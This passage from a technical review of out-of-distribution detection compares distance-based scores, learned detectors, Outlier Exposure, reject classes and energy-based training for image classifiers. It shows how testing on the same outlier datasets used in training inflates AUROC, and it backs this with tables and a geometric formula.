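For example, one CIFAR-100 detector trains on half of the house numbers, and another trains on half of each of the other five datasets. Both are tested on the remaining house numbers, so the difficulty of detecting house numbers can't explain the gap. A shortage of training outliers can't explain it either, since the held-out version has more of them for all eleven datasets except SSB-hard, a large set of near outliers for ImageNet.

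### What each detector keeps on a new dataset

Many of the detectors use distances between a picture's features and the average features of each class. Let $\phi$ be the picture's features, scaled to length one, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

$$d_c = (\phi - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c)$$

The covariance makes a gap count for more in directions where inliers vary little.

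The score that needs no outliers, VarRatio, combines the nearest of these distances with their variance across classes:

$$S = \log \min_c d_c - \log \mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

A high score suggests an outlier. Suppose a network has four classes and an inlier is close to one class and far from the rest, with distances of 2, 20, 20 and 22. The smallest distance is 2 and the variance is 66, so the score is $\log(2/66) = -3.5$. An outlier that is fairly far from all four classes, with distances of 12, 18, 20 and 22, has a variance of 14 and scores $\log(12/14) = -0.15$.

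The other detectors learn from labelled outliers. One adjusts a single constant that balances the nearest distance against the variance. Others combine 13 summary scores, including the nearest distance, the energy and the gap between the two largest logits. None of these scores shows which class the picture resembles. The most flexible detectors use the features themselves, adjusted for their covariance. Some of the detectors are linear fits that penalise large weights, and others are small networks with two hidden layers.

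| Input and method | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.005 | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.015 |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.019 | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.048 |
| 13 summary scores, small network | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.035 | 0.876 | 0.798 | 0.079 |
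| Features, linear | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.073 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.198 |
| Features, small network | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.077 | 0.942 | 0.745 | 0.197 |

The inflation columns use unrounded scores, so they can differ by 0.001 from the gap between the printed figures.

On ImageNet, the linear fit to the features beats VarRatio by 0.098 in same-dataset tests, but by only 0.025 on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, a same-dataset gain of 0.137 becomes a loss of 0.061. A researcher who ran only same-dataset tests would choose one of the worst CIFAR-100 detectors in the table.

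The difference is larger at a working threshold. With 95% of inliers accepted, the linear fit to the features accepts 5.0% of ImageNet outliers in the same-dataset test and 35.3% in the held-out test. VarRatio accepts 41.7%, so the linear fit is still better, but by much less than in the same-dataset test. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit's false acceptance rate rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, which is worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

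On ImageNet, the inflation was largest for near outliers. For the linear fit, it was 0.151 on SSB-hard, which is in the near group, and 0.028 on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs in the far group.

### Hiding which class each distance belongs to

Flexible detectors differ from simple ones in several ways, so Lee and Kang ran a controlled comparison. They gave a linear detector the distances to all the classes, first in class order and then sorted by size. Both lists also included the squared length of the covariance-adjusted features. The two versions used the same numbers and fitting method, but only the list in class order showed which class each distance belonged to.

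They tested the full lists, which have 1,001 numbers for ImageNet and 101 for CIFAR-100, and shorter lists made of 13 random weighted sums of each full list's entries.

| Networks and input size | Sorted, same dataset | Sorted, held out | Inflation | Unsorted, same dataset | Unsorted, held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 13 sums | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.023 | 0.751 | 0.637 | 0.115 |
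| ImageNet, full list | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.901 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100, 13 sums | 0.854 | 0.797 | 0.057 | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-100, full list | 0.869 | 0.800 | 0.068 | 0.930 | 0.761 | 0.168 |

Inflation was higher for the unsorted list on all 17 networks at both sizes. With 13 sums on ImageNet, hiding the class reduced the inflation by four fifths.

The unsorted version's greater inflation at 13 sums does not seem to be simply a result of poor detection. On CIFAR-100, a sorted version reduced to four sums had the same held-out AUROC as the full unsorted list (0.761), but its inflation was 0.041, compared with 0.168 for the unsorted list.

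Low inflation doesn't show that a detector works well, though, since one that guesses has no inflation. The held-out score is what matters in use, and it supports sorting less clearly. With the full lists, sorting raised the held-out AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 0.039 but lowered it on ImageNet by 0.012. The ImageNet result also depended on the penalty on large weights. The unsorted list did better on nine of the 11 networks when Lee and Kang chose the penalty separately for each fit, but on only two when they used one fixed penalty.

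The most extreme case was DenseNet-BC on CIFAR-100. The unsorted list did better in same-dataset tests, with an AUROC of 0.931 against 0.885 for the sorted list. On held-out datasets, the unsorted list fell to 0.682 and the sorted list to 0.817.

### More parameters and more outlier datasets

Overfitting is the obvious explanation for inflation, and the usual way to reduce it is to use a smaller model. Lee and Kang tested the effect of model size by keeping the 13 summary scores as the input and increasing the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The extra parameters helped only with outliers from familiar datasets. On ImageNet, the same-dataset AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.934, while the held-out AUROC fell slightly, from 0.902 to 0.898.

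They nearly doubled inflation, from 0.019 to 0.036, but the choice of input had a larger effect. Replacing the 13 summary scores with 13 random weighted sums of the features raised inflation to 0.109 without adding parameters. This weakens the earlier guess, based on parameter counts, that boosting should lose more than ScoreSVM on unseen outliers. Whether the input reveals the class may matter more than the number of parameters.

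Adding outlier datasets helped both versions of the distance list. The table gives held-out AUROCs, averaged over every possible choice of training datasets.

| Outlier datasets in training | ImageNet, sorted | ImageNet, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted | CIFAR-100, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.764 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.784 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.793 | 0.729 |
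| 4 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.797 | 0.746 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.800 | 0.761 |

With a single training dataset, sorting gave better results on both benchmarks. On ImageNet, the unsorted list did better than the sorted one once there were three training datasets. The unsorted results were still improving at the largest number of datasets available, so a bigger collection of outliers might improve them further.

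These fits seldom justified the labels they needed. Only the unsorted ImageNet detector beat VarRatio, and only with three or more training datasets.

### Inflation as a length and an angle

For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derived a formula for the loss on a new dataset. Let $\Delta_t$ be the average input from outlier dataset $t$ minus the average inlier. Suppose that inliers and outliers have the same covariance, which $\Sigma$ now denotes for whatever input the detector receives. A linear detector with weights $w$ separates the two groups by

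$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta_t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

The separation $d'$ is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The best weights for detecting dataset $t$ are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$. Substituting them gives the separation in a same-dataset test:

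$$d'_{\text{same}} = \frac{\Delta_t^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}{\sqrt{\Delta_t^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert$$

Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$ is a length that takes the covariance into account. In the held-out test, the detector has to use the average displacement $\bar\Delta$ of the other outlier datasets, so its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta$:

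$$d'_{\text{held out}} = \frac{\bar\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}{\lVert \bar\Delta \rVert} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$$

The angle $\theta_t$ lies between $\Delta_t$ and $\bar\Delta$. Subtracting gives

$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

The separation does not fall if all the outlier datasets differ from the inliers in the same direction. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the training and new outliers differ from the inliers in opposite directions. The training outliers were centred on 2 and the new ones on −2, so the length is 2 and the cosine is −1. The separation therefore falls by $2 \times (1+1) = 4$, from 2 to −2, which matches the fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.08 in that example.

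A small example, which ignores the covariance for simplicity, shows how sorting changes the angle. Suppose a network has three equally common classes, cat, frog and truck, and every inlier is at distance 2 from its own class and 20 from the other two. The distances averaged over all inliers are then (14, 14, 14). Suppose also that outliers in one dataset look slightly like frogs, and those in another look slightly like trucks.

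| | Frog-like outliers | Truck-like outliers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances in class order | (20, 11, 20) | (20, 20, 11) | |
| Displacement from the average inlier | (6, −3, 6) | (6, 6, −3) | 0 |
| Sorted distances | (11, 20, 20) | (11, 20, 20) | |
| Displacement from a sorted inlier, (2, 20, 20) | (9, 0, 0) | (9, 0, 0) | 1 |

All four displacements have length 9. In class order, the two datasets' displacements are at right angles, so training a linear detector on one dataset does not help it detect the other. After sorting, the displacements are identical, so everything the detector learns from one dataset applies to the other.

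Real networks showed a less extreme version of this. Lee and Kang compared the 13 summary scores, which hide the class, with 13 random weighted sums of the features, which can reveal it.

| Input | Length | Cosine | Predicted loss of separation | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 summary scores | 1.61 | 0.891 | 1.61 × (1 − 0.891) = 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 13 sums of features | 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.55 × (1 − 0.403) = 0.33 | 0.41 |

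The summary scores separate outliers from inliers about three times as far as the sums of features do, but they lose less on a new dataset because different outlier datasets shift them in similar directions. The formula predicts that AUROC is inflated by 0.028 for the summary scores and 0.089 for the sums of features, and the measured values were 0.019 and 0.109.

Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network, the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.973. Among inputs that hide the class, it was 0.844. The formula is exact only for ideal linear detectors with a shared covariance, and the measured loss ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted loss.

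Lee and Kang point out that the formula uses only the training data, so applying it doesn't require a held-out test. This saves little work in practice, because calculating the angle requires labelled outliers from at least two datasets, and anyone who has those can hold one out for the test.

### Tuning one constant on validation outliers

Many published detectors use labelled outliers only to set one or two constants. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, proposed a familiarity score of this kind:

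$$S = -\min_c d_c + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

They chose $\alpha$ on OpenOOD v1.5's validation outliers, which for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O. The best values were 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1 for three networks.

Lee and Kang found essentially no inflation when they tuned this constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset. Inflation averaged −0.0002 on ImageNet and 0.0001 on CIFAR-100. For individual networks, it stayed within 0.003 of zero on ImageNet but reached −0.012 for one CIFAR-100 architecture.

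The test's design partly explains this result. The validation dataset is only one of five test datasets for ImageNet and one of six for CIFAR-100, so most of the scores already came from held-out datasets. In the table of detectors, tuning the constant on the test dataset itself adds 0.005 on ImageNet, so the same gain on one dataset in five would raise the average by only 0.001. Still, a constant chosen on the validation dataset worked as well as one chosen on the other test datasets, so the practice is sound for a single constant.

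Tuning the constant also gains little. With the tuned constant, held-out AUROC was 0.894 on ImageNet and 0.807 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.891 and 0.808 for VarRatio. Kim and Yoon likewise tried a ratio with no constant on one ImageNet network, and it scored 0.884, compared with 0.882 for the tuned version.

A tuned value of $\alpha$ may not suit another network, even one with the same design. Lee and Kang found best values of 0.076 and 0.007 for two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. This happens because doubling the scale of the features multiplies the squared distances by 4 and their variance by 16, so the same $\alpha$ gives the variance four times as much weight. VarRatio avoids the problem because a change of scale adds the same amount to every score. A detector that works well on one kind of image may also do badly on another. Wisell and Sekeh (2026) found in *SABRE*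 that some leading detectors for ordinary photographs did worse than guessing on tissue slides.

### Tuning without outside outliers

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed that the choice of tuning outliers can change which detector ranks first. They proposed instead leaving out some of the network's own classes, training a new network on the rest and treating the missing classes as outliers. Their method repeats this with different missing classes, picks the constants that work best on average and applies them to the original network.

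Detectors with several constants benefited most. One of these, PLF, reshapes the network's features with a function that has seven adjustable constants. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC over six outlier datasets was 0.676 when PLF was tuned on random noise, 0.801 when it was tuned on slightly altered inliers, and 0.809 when it was tuned on left-out classes.

On ImageNet, PLF detected far outliers better after tuning on real outliers from OpenImage-O (AUROC 0.953) than after tuning on left-out classes (0.919). Some of that difference may come from overlap, because OpenImage-O is also one of the three far datasets in the test. For near outliers, tuning on left-out classes worked better, with an AUROC of 0.781 against 0.768.

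The method needs the original training data and a lot of retraining. For CIFAR-100, Mondal and colleagues tried eight different numbers of missing classes, with ten random selections for each, which required training 80 extra networks. When Lee and Kang used the method to choose their single constant for CIFAR-100, the result scored below VarRatio, and the chosen value varied tenfold depending on which classes were left out.

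Left-out classes can also serve as the outliers for training a second-stage classifier. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) trained a small network this way, on the outputs of a classifier trained without some of the classes. They then used this network as a detector for the full classifier. A booster could be trained the same way, but this would require training at least one extra base network.

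### Boosted classifiers on softmax vectors

An unsorted softmax vector reveals class identity much as an unsorted list of distances does. If the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the classes are equally common, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-d_c/2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/2}}$$

The smallest distance then corresponds to the largest probability, and sorting either list hides the same information.

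This suggests that sorting softmax vectors should reduce a booster's inflation, but Lee and Kang tested only linear models and small networks, and none on softmax inputs. The distances also contain information that the softmax discards, so an outlier far from every class may stand out in the sorted distances but not in the sorted softmax vector.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich provide the closest direct evidence. They gave a small network sorted class scores, mainly to predict the classifier's mistakes, and report that hiding the class helped "in most cases". The network used only the largest 5, 10 or 20 scores, depending on the dataset. Logits consistently worked better than softmax probabilities, which supports the earlier argument for sorted logits. But they too used no trees and do not report inflation.

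Diers and Pigorsch trained their booster on unsorted vectors and a single outlier dataset. In Lee and Kang's tests, sorting helped most when there was only one outlier dataset, raising the held-out AUROC by 0.035 on ImageNet and 0.094 on CIFAR-100. The booster's weak result on the CIFAR-100 network could therefore come from learning which classes food pictures resemble. Its success on the car network shows that unsorted vectors and one outlier dataset can also work very well.

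Recognising a dataset did not inflate the AUROCs published in 2021, because the booster was not trained on any of the test datasets. How much it would inflate scores on new images from the training datasets is unknown, since Diers and Pigorsch report no such scores. Testing the booster on new food pictures would not be enough to measure this, because food may be easier or harder to detect than house numbers.

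A proper measurement would be to train one booster on half of the house-number pictures and another on food pictures, then test both on the remaining house-number pictures. Repeating this with sorted vectors would show whether sorting helps trees as it helped linear detectors. The base network would need to process each picture only once, because all the boosters could use the same saved softmax vectors.

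## Other uses of the same labelled outliers

The gradient-boosted classifier uses labelled outliers only after the base network is trained. Anyone who can change the network's weights can also use the outliers during training to lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, provide examples for an extra class, or shift the overall level of the logits.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the method that competed with the booster in the 2021 experiment. It trains the network to give outliers the same probability for every class. The loss adds a term for outliers $x'$ to the usual one for an inlier $x$ of class $y$:

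$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

Suppose a network for cats, dogs and rabbits gives an outlier the logits 4, 1 and 0, so its softmax vector is (0.936, 0.047, 0.017). The outlier term is then 2.40. Its minimum is $\log 3$, or 1.10, when all three probabilities are equal. The slope of the term with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/K$, which is 0.603, −0.287 and −0.316 here. A training step therefore lowers the logit for "cat" and raises the other two.

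Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned image networks in this way, usually for ten passes through the inlier data. The table gives AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability before and after fine-tuning.

| Base network | All unseen outliers, before | After | Nearest outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
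| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

The averages include artificial noise, which is easy to detect after exposure. For two of the three networks, the nearest outliers remained almost as hard to detect as before.

Fine-tuning with outliers barely changed the CIFAR-10 network's classification error, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start reduced it to 4.26%. However, Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of its known classes, a drop that tests on ordinary pictures can miss. They attribute it to training that rewards uncertainty over a wide range of inputs. A booster avoids this drop because it doesn't change the labels the network assigns.

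After Outlier Exposure, the softmax probabilities below the maximum still help detect unfamiliar inputs. On a Tiny ImageNet network, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the maximum softmax probability with a score that measures how far the whole vector is from uniform, and the AUROC rose from 0.922 to 0.955. A gradient-boosted classifier might therefore improve detection even after exposure.

### Reject classes and energy-based training

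The labelled outliers can also serve as training examples for a reject class, an extra output for "none of the known classes". The softmax then has $K+1$ entries. A detector can use the probability of the reject class as its outlier score, or look for a low maximum among the other $K$ entries.

Energy-based training works on the overall level of the logits, $L(x) = \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. It adds penalties for inliers whose level is below a margin $a$ and for outliers whose level is above a lower margin $b$:

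$$\max\big(0,\,a-L(x_{\text{in}})\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\,L(x_{\text{out}})-b\big)^2$$

With $a = 9$ and $b = 2$, an outlier with the logits (8, 0, 0) has a level of about 8 and a penalty of about 36. Subtracting 6 from every logit removes the penalty but leaves the softmax vector unchanged. A booster that receives only softmax vectors could miss everything the network had learned about outliers, so energy-based training suits systems with access to the logits.

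### The score each method learns

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what these methods would compute with unlimited data and perfect training. Let $q$ be the probability that an input is an inlier rather than a training outlier, according to the ideal discriminator described earlier, and let $c$ be the largest class probability from an ideal classifier of inliers.

| Method | Score for familiarity |
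|---|---|
| Separate inlier–outlier discriminator | $q$ |
| Energy-based training | ranks inputs as $q$ does |
| Reject class, one minus its probability | $q$ |
| Reject class, largest known-class probability | $qc$ |
| Outlier Exposure, largest probability | $qc + (1-q)/K$ |

The fourth score arises because a network with a reject class divides the probability $q$ among the known classes, and the most likely class gets a share $c$ of it. Under Outlier Exposure, inputs like $x$ have a real label in a fraction $q$ of cases and a uniform target in the rest, so the best prediction averages the labels and uniform targets over all these cases.

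The last two scores depend less on the choice of outliers because they also use the classifier's confidence, which comes from the inlier labels. Four invented inputs to a ten-class network illustrate the benefit and the drawback of this.

| Input | $q$ | $c$ | $qc$ | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary inlier | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| outlier unlike those in training | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
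| ambiguous inlier | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| outlier like those in training | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The discriminator alone wrongly ranks the new kind of outlier above the ordinary inlier. Adding confidence to the score corrects this, but it also moves the ambiguous inlier below the familiar kind of outlier, a pair the discriminator had ranked correctly. If the outliers in deployment match those in training, $q$ alone is the best score.

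### Separate and shared discriminators

Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared a discriminator trained as a separate network with one that shared every layer except the last with the classifier. All the detectors trained on outliers used OpenImages for them. The figures are the percentage of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, and the combined scores use the Outlier Exposure formula.

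| Detector | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Separate discriminator | 23.5% | 83.8% | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| Separate, combined with confidence | 21.4% | 60.0% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Shared discriminator | 19.6% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 95.3% |
| Shared, combined with confidence | 16.1% | 58.7% | 33.1% | 82.7% |
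| Outlier Exposure | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |

Sharing features helped the discriminator, though only slightly on CIFAR-100. Combining the shared discriminator with a separately trained ordinary classifier gave almost the same averages, 16.0% and 33.4%. The base network can therefore stay unchanged while a second network, trained on both the classes and the outliers, serves only as a detector. This requires access to the labelled training data and running both networks.

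A booster on a frozen network falls between the two designs. It benefits from features the classifier learned for its own task, but those features never adapt to the outliers. The booster also receives only the softmax outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test such a detector, so their results only suggest that it gains part of the advantage of sharing.

Their scores also suggest a change that needs little extra computation: multiplying the booster's inlier probability by the maximum softmax probability. This might have helped the 2021 booster detect CIFAR-10 pictures on the CIFAR-100 network, but it could do harm on the car network, where confidence performed poorly. Adding confidence to the separate CIFAR-100 discriminator had similarly mixed effects, improving its results on near outliers but raising its false acceptance of house numbers from 14.3% to 69.4%. Once the booster's probability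 is multiplied by another number, the ratio of outliers to inliers in its training table also affects the ranking.

### An explicit outlier class for plant diseases

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared several of these methods on photographs of apple leaves. The base network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, classifies each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The inlier collection has 15,675 pictures. The training outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes. The test outliers came from three other datasets, so these are held-out-dataset tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the five per-class accuracies.

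| Method | Outliers in training | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, no retraining | no | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Five independent yes/no outputs | no | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy-based training | yes | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
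| Explicit outlier class | yes | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The outlier class was almost perfect on three sources absent from its training data. Shah treats it as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor because it needs labelled outliers from the start. But Outlier Exposure and energy-based training used the same 1,600 pictures, so the difference is when the network received them.

The training also differed, because the network with the outlier class restarted from ImageNet weights and used independent yes/no outputs, while Outlier Exposure and energy-based training fine-tuned the finished softmax classifier at a low learning rate. The fairest comparison for the outlier class is therefore with the five independent outputs, which already did much better than softmax without any outliers, and the gain over them is still large.

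The narrowness of the task probably explains much of this result. All the inliers are apple leaves, so the network can learn a rule close to "not an apple leaf" from a varied set of other objects, and that rule works for cars, textures and flowers. Li and colleagues' reject class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, had no such simple rule to learn and failed on hamsters. A harder test for the plant network would be an apple disease missing from its training data. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, training on examples of one unknown disease did not help detectors recognise others.

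The baseline figures also need some caution, because the softmax's AUROC on flowers is 0.415 in the results table but 0.58 in the text. Both are below the 0.81 obtained on the same unmodified network by measuring the distance from a picture's features to those of its five nearest training pictures. The network therefore had more information than its softmax output contained, and a second stage for it should use features if they are available.

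Shah also found that retraining with a high learning rate and a strong outlier term made the network's predictions nearly uniform on the leaves themselves. Training with outliers from the start, which Hendrycks and colleagues had found to work best, did not converge reliably on a dataset of this size.

### The standard benchmark and related outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a broader comparison in *AOE*, using the OpenOOD v1.5 datasets. Their method, also called AOE, replaces the uniform target in Outlier Exposure with a smoothed version of the network's own prediction, because a uniform target ignores that a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat. T2FNorm changes how the network trains but uses no outliers. The figures are AUROCs.

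| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| T2FNorm | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.798 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.934 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| Reject class | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.889 | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.898 |
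| AOE, joint training | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.892 |

Outlier Exposure's large gain on near outliers for CIFAR-100 may come from its training outliers. They were drawn from Tiny ImageNet-597, and Tiny ImageNet is one of the two near test sets. The classes do not overlap, but the collections are closely related. A detector could reach the average of 0.883 with a perfect score on Tiny ImageNet and only 0.766 on CIFAR-10. The two earlier studies trained on other outliers, and neither found a real gain on CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-100 network.

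The training outliers for ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, were the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. Inliers and training outliers came from the same collection, so the network could not separate them by differences between datasets. Outlier Exposure gained only 0.012 on near outliers and lost 0.019 on far ones. T2FNorm, which uses no training outliers, was much better on far outliers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as inliers and 800 others as outliers. The paper's own method had a lower AUROC than Outlier Exposure (0.808 against 0.858) but did better at a fixed threshold.

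One way to prevent such overlap is to train on far outliers when testing on near ones, and vice versa. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes this approach.

### Choosing the training outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved a bound that separates the number of outliers from their relevance. Under certain assumptions, it has the form

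$$R_{\text{unseen}} \le R^{*}_{\text{train}} + \alpha L W + \text{sampling error}$$

Here $R_{\text{unseen}}$ is the trained network's combined loss on inliers and unseen outliers, and $R^{*}_{\text{train}}$ is the lowest loss achievable on inliers and training outliers. The distance $W$ is how far, on average, outliers would have to move to turn the training distribution into the unseen one. The constant $\alpha$ is the weight on outliers, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with training outliers around 2 and new ones around −2, $W$ is 4. Adding more pictures from the same source reduces only the sampling error. The bound only limits how high the loss can be, so detection may still succeed when $W$ is large.

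Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of $W$ by training on the hardest artificial outliers within a set distance of the real ones. Their method beat Outlier Exposure in their own CIFAR tests. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, it raised the far AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.814 to 0.824 but lowered the near AUROC from 0.883 to 0.860. Artificial variations on the training outliers are therefore not a reliable replacement for new kinds of outlier.

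The variety of the outliers seems to matter more than their quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to outliers from 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, the average area under the precision–recall curve, a measure sensitive to false alarms, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively. If that average included tests on CIFAR-100, as it did in their other CIFAR-10 experiments, part of the gain came from testing on the same dataset that supplied the training outliers. Cutting the much more varied Tiny Images collection to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference.

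Recent work on text has found similar results. *DROID* (2025), which detects requests that a chatbot was not built to handle, gained little from using more than several hundred outliers of each type. Artificial outliers close to the known requests were particularly effective at tightening the boundaries around those requests. However, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest outliers but became slightly worse on noise.

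Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) found in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that performance depended more on the quality of the outliers' labels than on the number or subject of the outliers. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as animals and household items, into street scenes. The generator sometimes painted another car instead, or nothing at all, so they used a second model to check each result.

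*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, found little research on how the choice of outliers affects results. A varied collection of outliers may also not exist. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine sounds, where recordings of normal operation are plentiful but the detector may have to work with few outliers.

### Access, cost and accuracy

| Option | Access required | Main cost | Effect on classification | Labelled outliers |
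|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest probability | almost none | none | none |
| Distance score | features and training inliers | storing class statistics | none | none, or a few to tune one constant |
| Booster on softmax vectors | all class probabilities and validation inliers | fitting small trees | none | yes |
| Separate network as detector | inputs and training inliers | training and running a second network | none | yes |
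| Outlier Exposure | weights and training data | fine-tuning | usually under one point; more on altered inliers | yes |
| Energy-based training | weights and training data | fine-tuning and choosing margins | a loss of 1 to 4 points | yes |
| Reject class | weights and training data | retraining with an extra output | from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 1 | yes |

The accuracy column covers the experiments in this section. It ignores inliers that the detector refuses.

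If the weights and training data are available, Outlier Exposure or a reject class is worth trying before a booster. The only direct comparison on the same training outliers is the 2021 experiment, where Outlier Exposure had the lower equal-weight error on three networks and the booster had the lower error on two. Without relevant examples, any of these methods is unlikely to solve the problem of detecting near outliers.

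Even when the network is frozen, a separate detector can use the original inputs, and distance scores can use the features. A second stage on the outputs is the only way to use labelled outliers when the weights cannot change, the features are hidden and running another model on the inputs is impractical. This can happen when a remote service returns only class probabilities and the device sending the pictures is too weak to run a second image network, or when a company has kept the probabilities but deleted the pictures.

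A second stage that scores detections cannot flag an unfamiliar object if the object detector proposes no box around it. On LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with unexpected obstacles, Ilyas and colleagues found that an ordinary object detector located 28.7% of the obstacles. Training it with an outlier class raised this to 64.6%.
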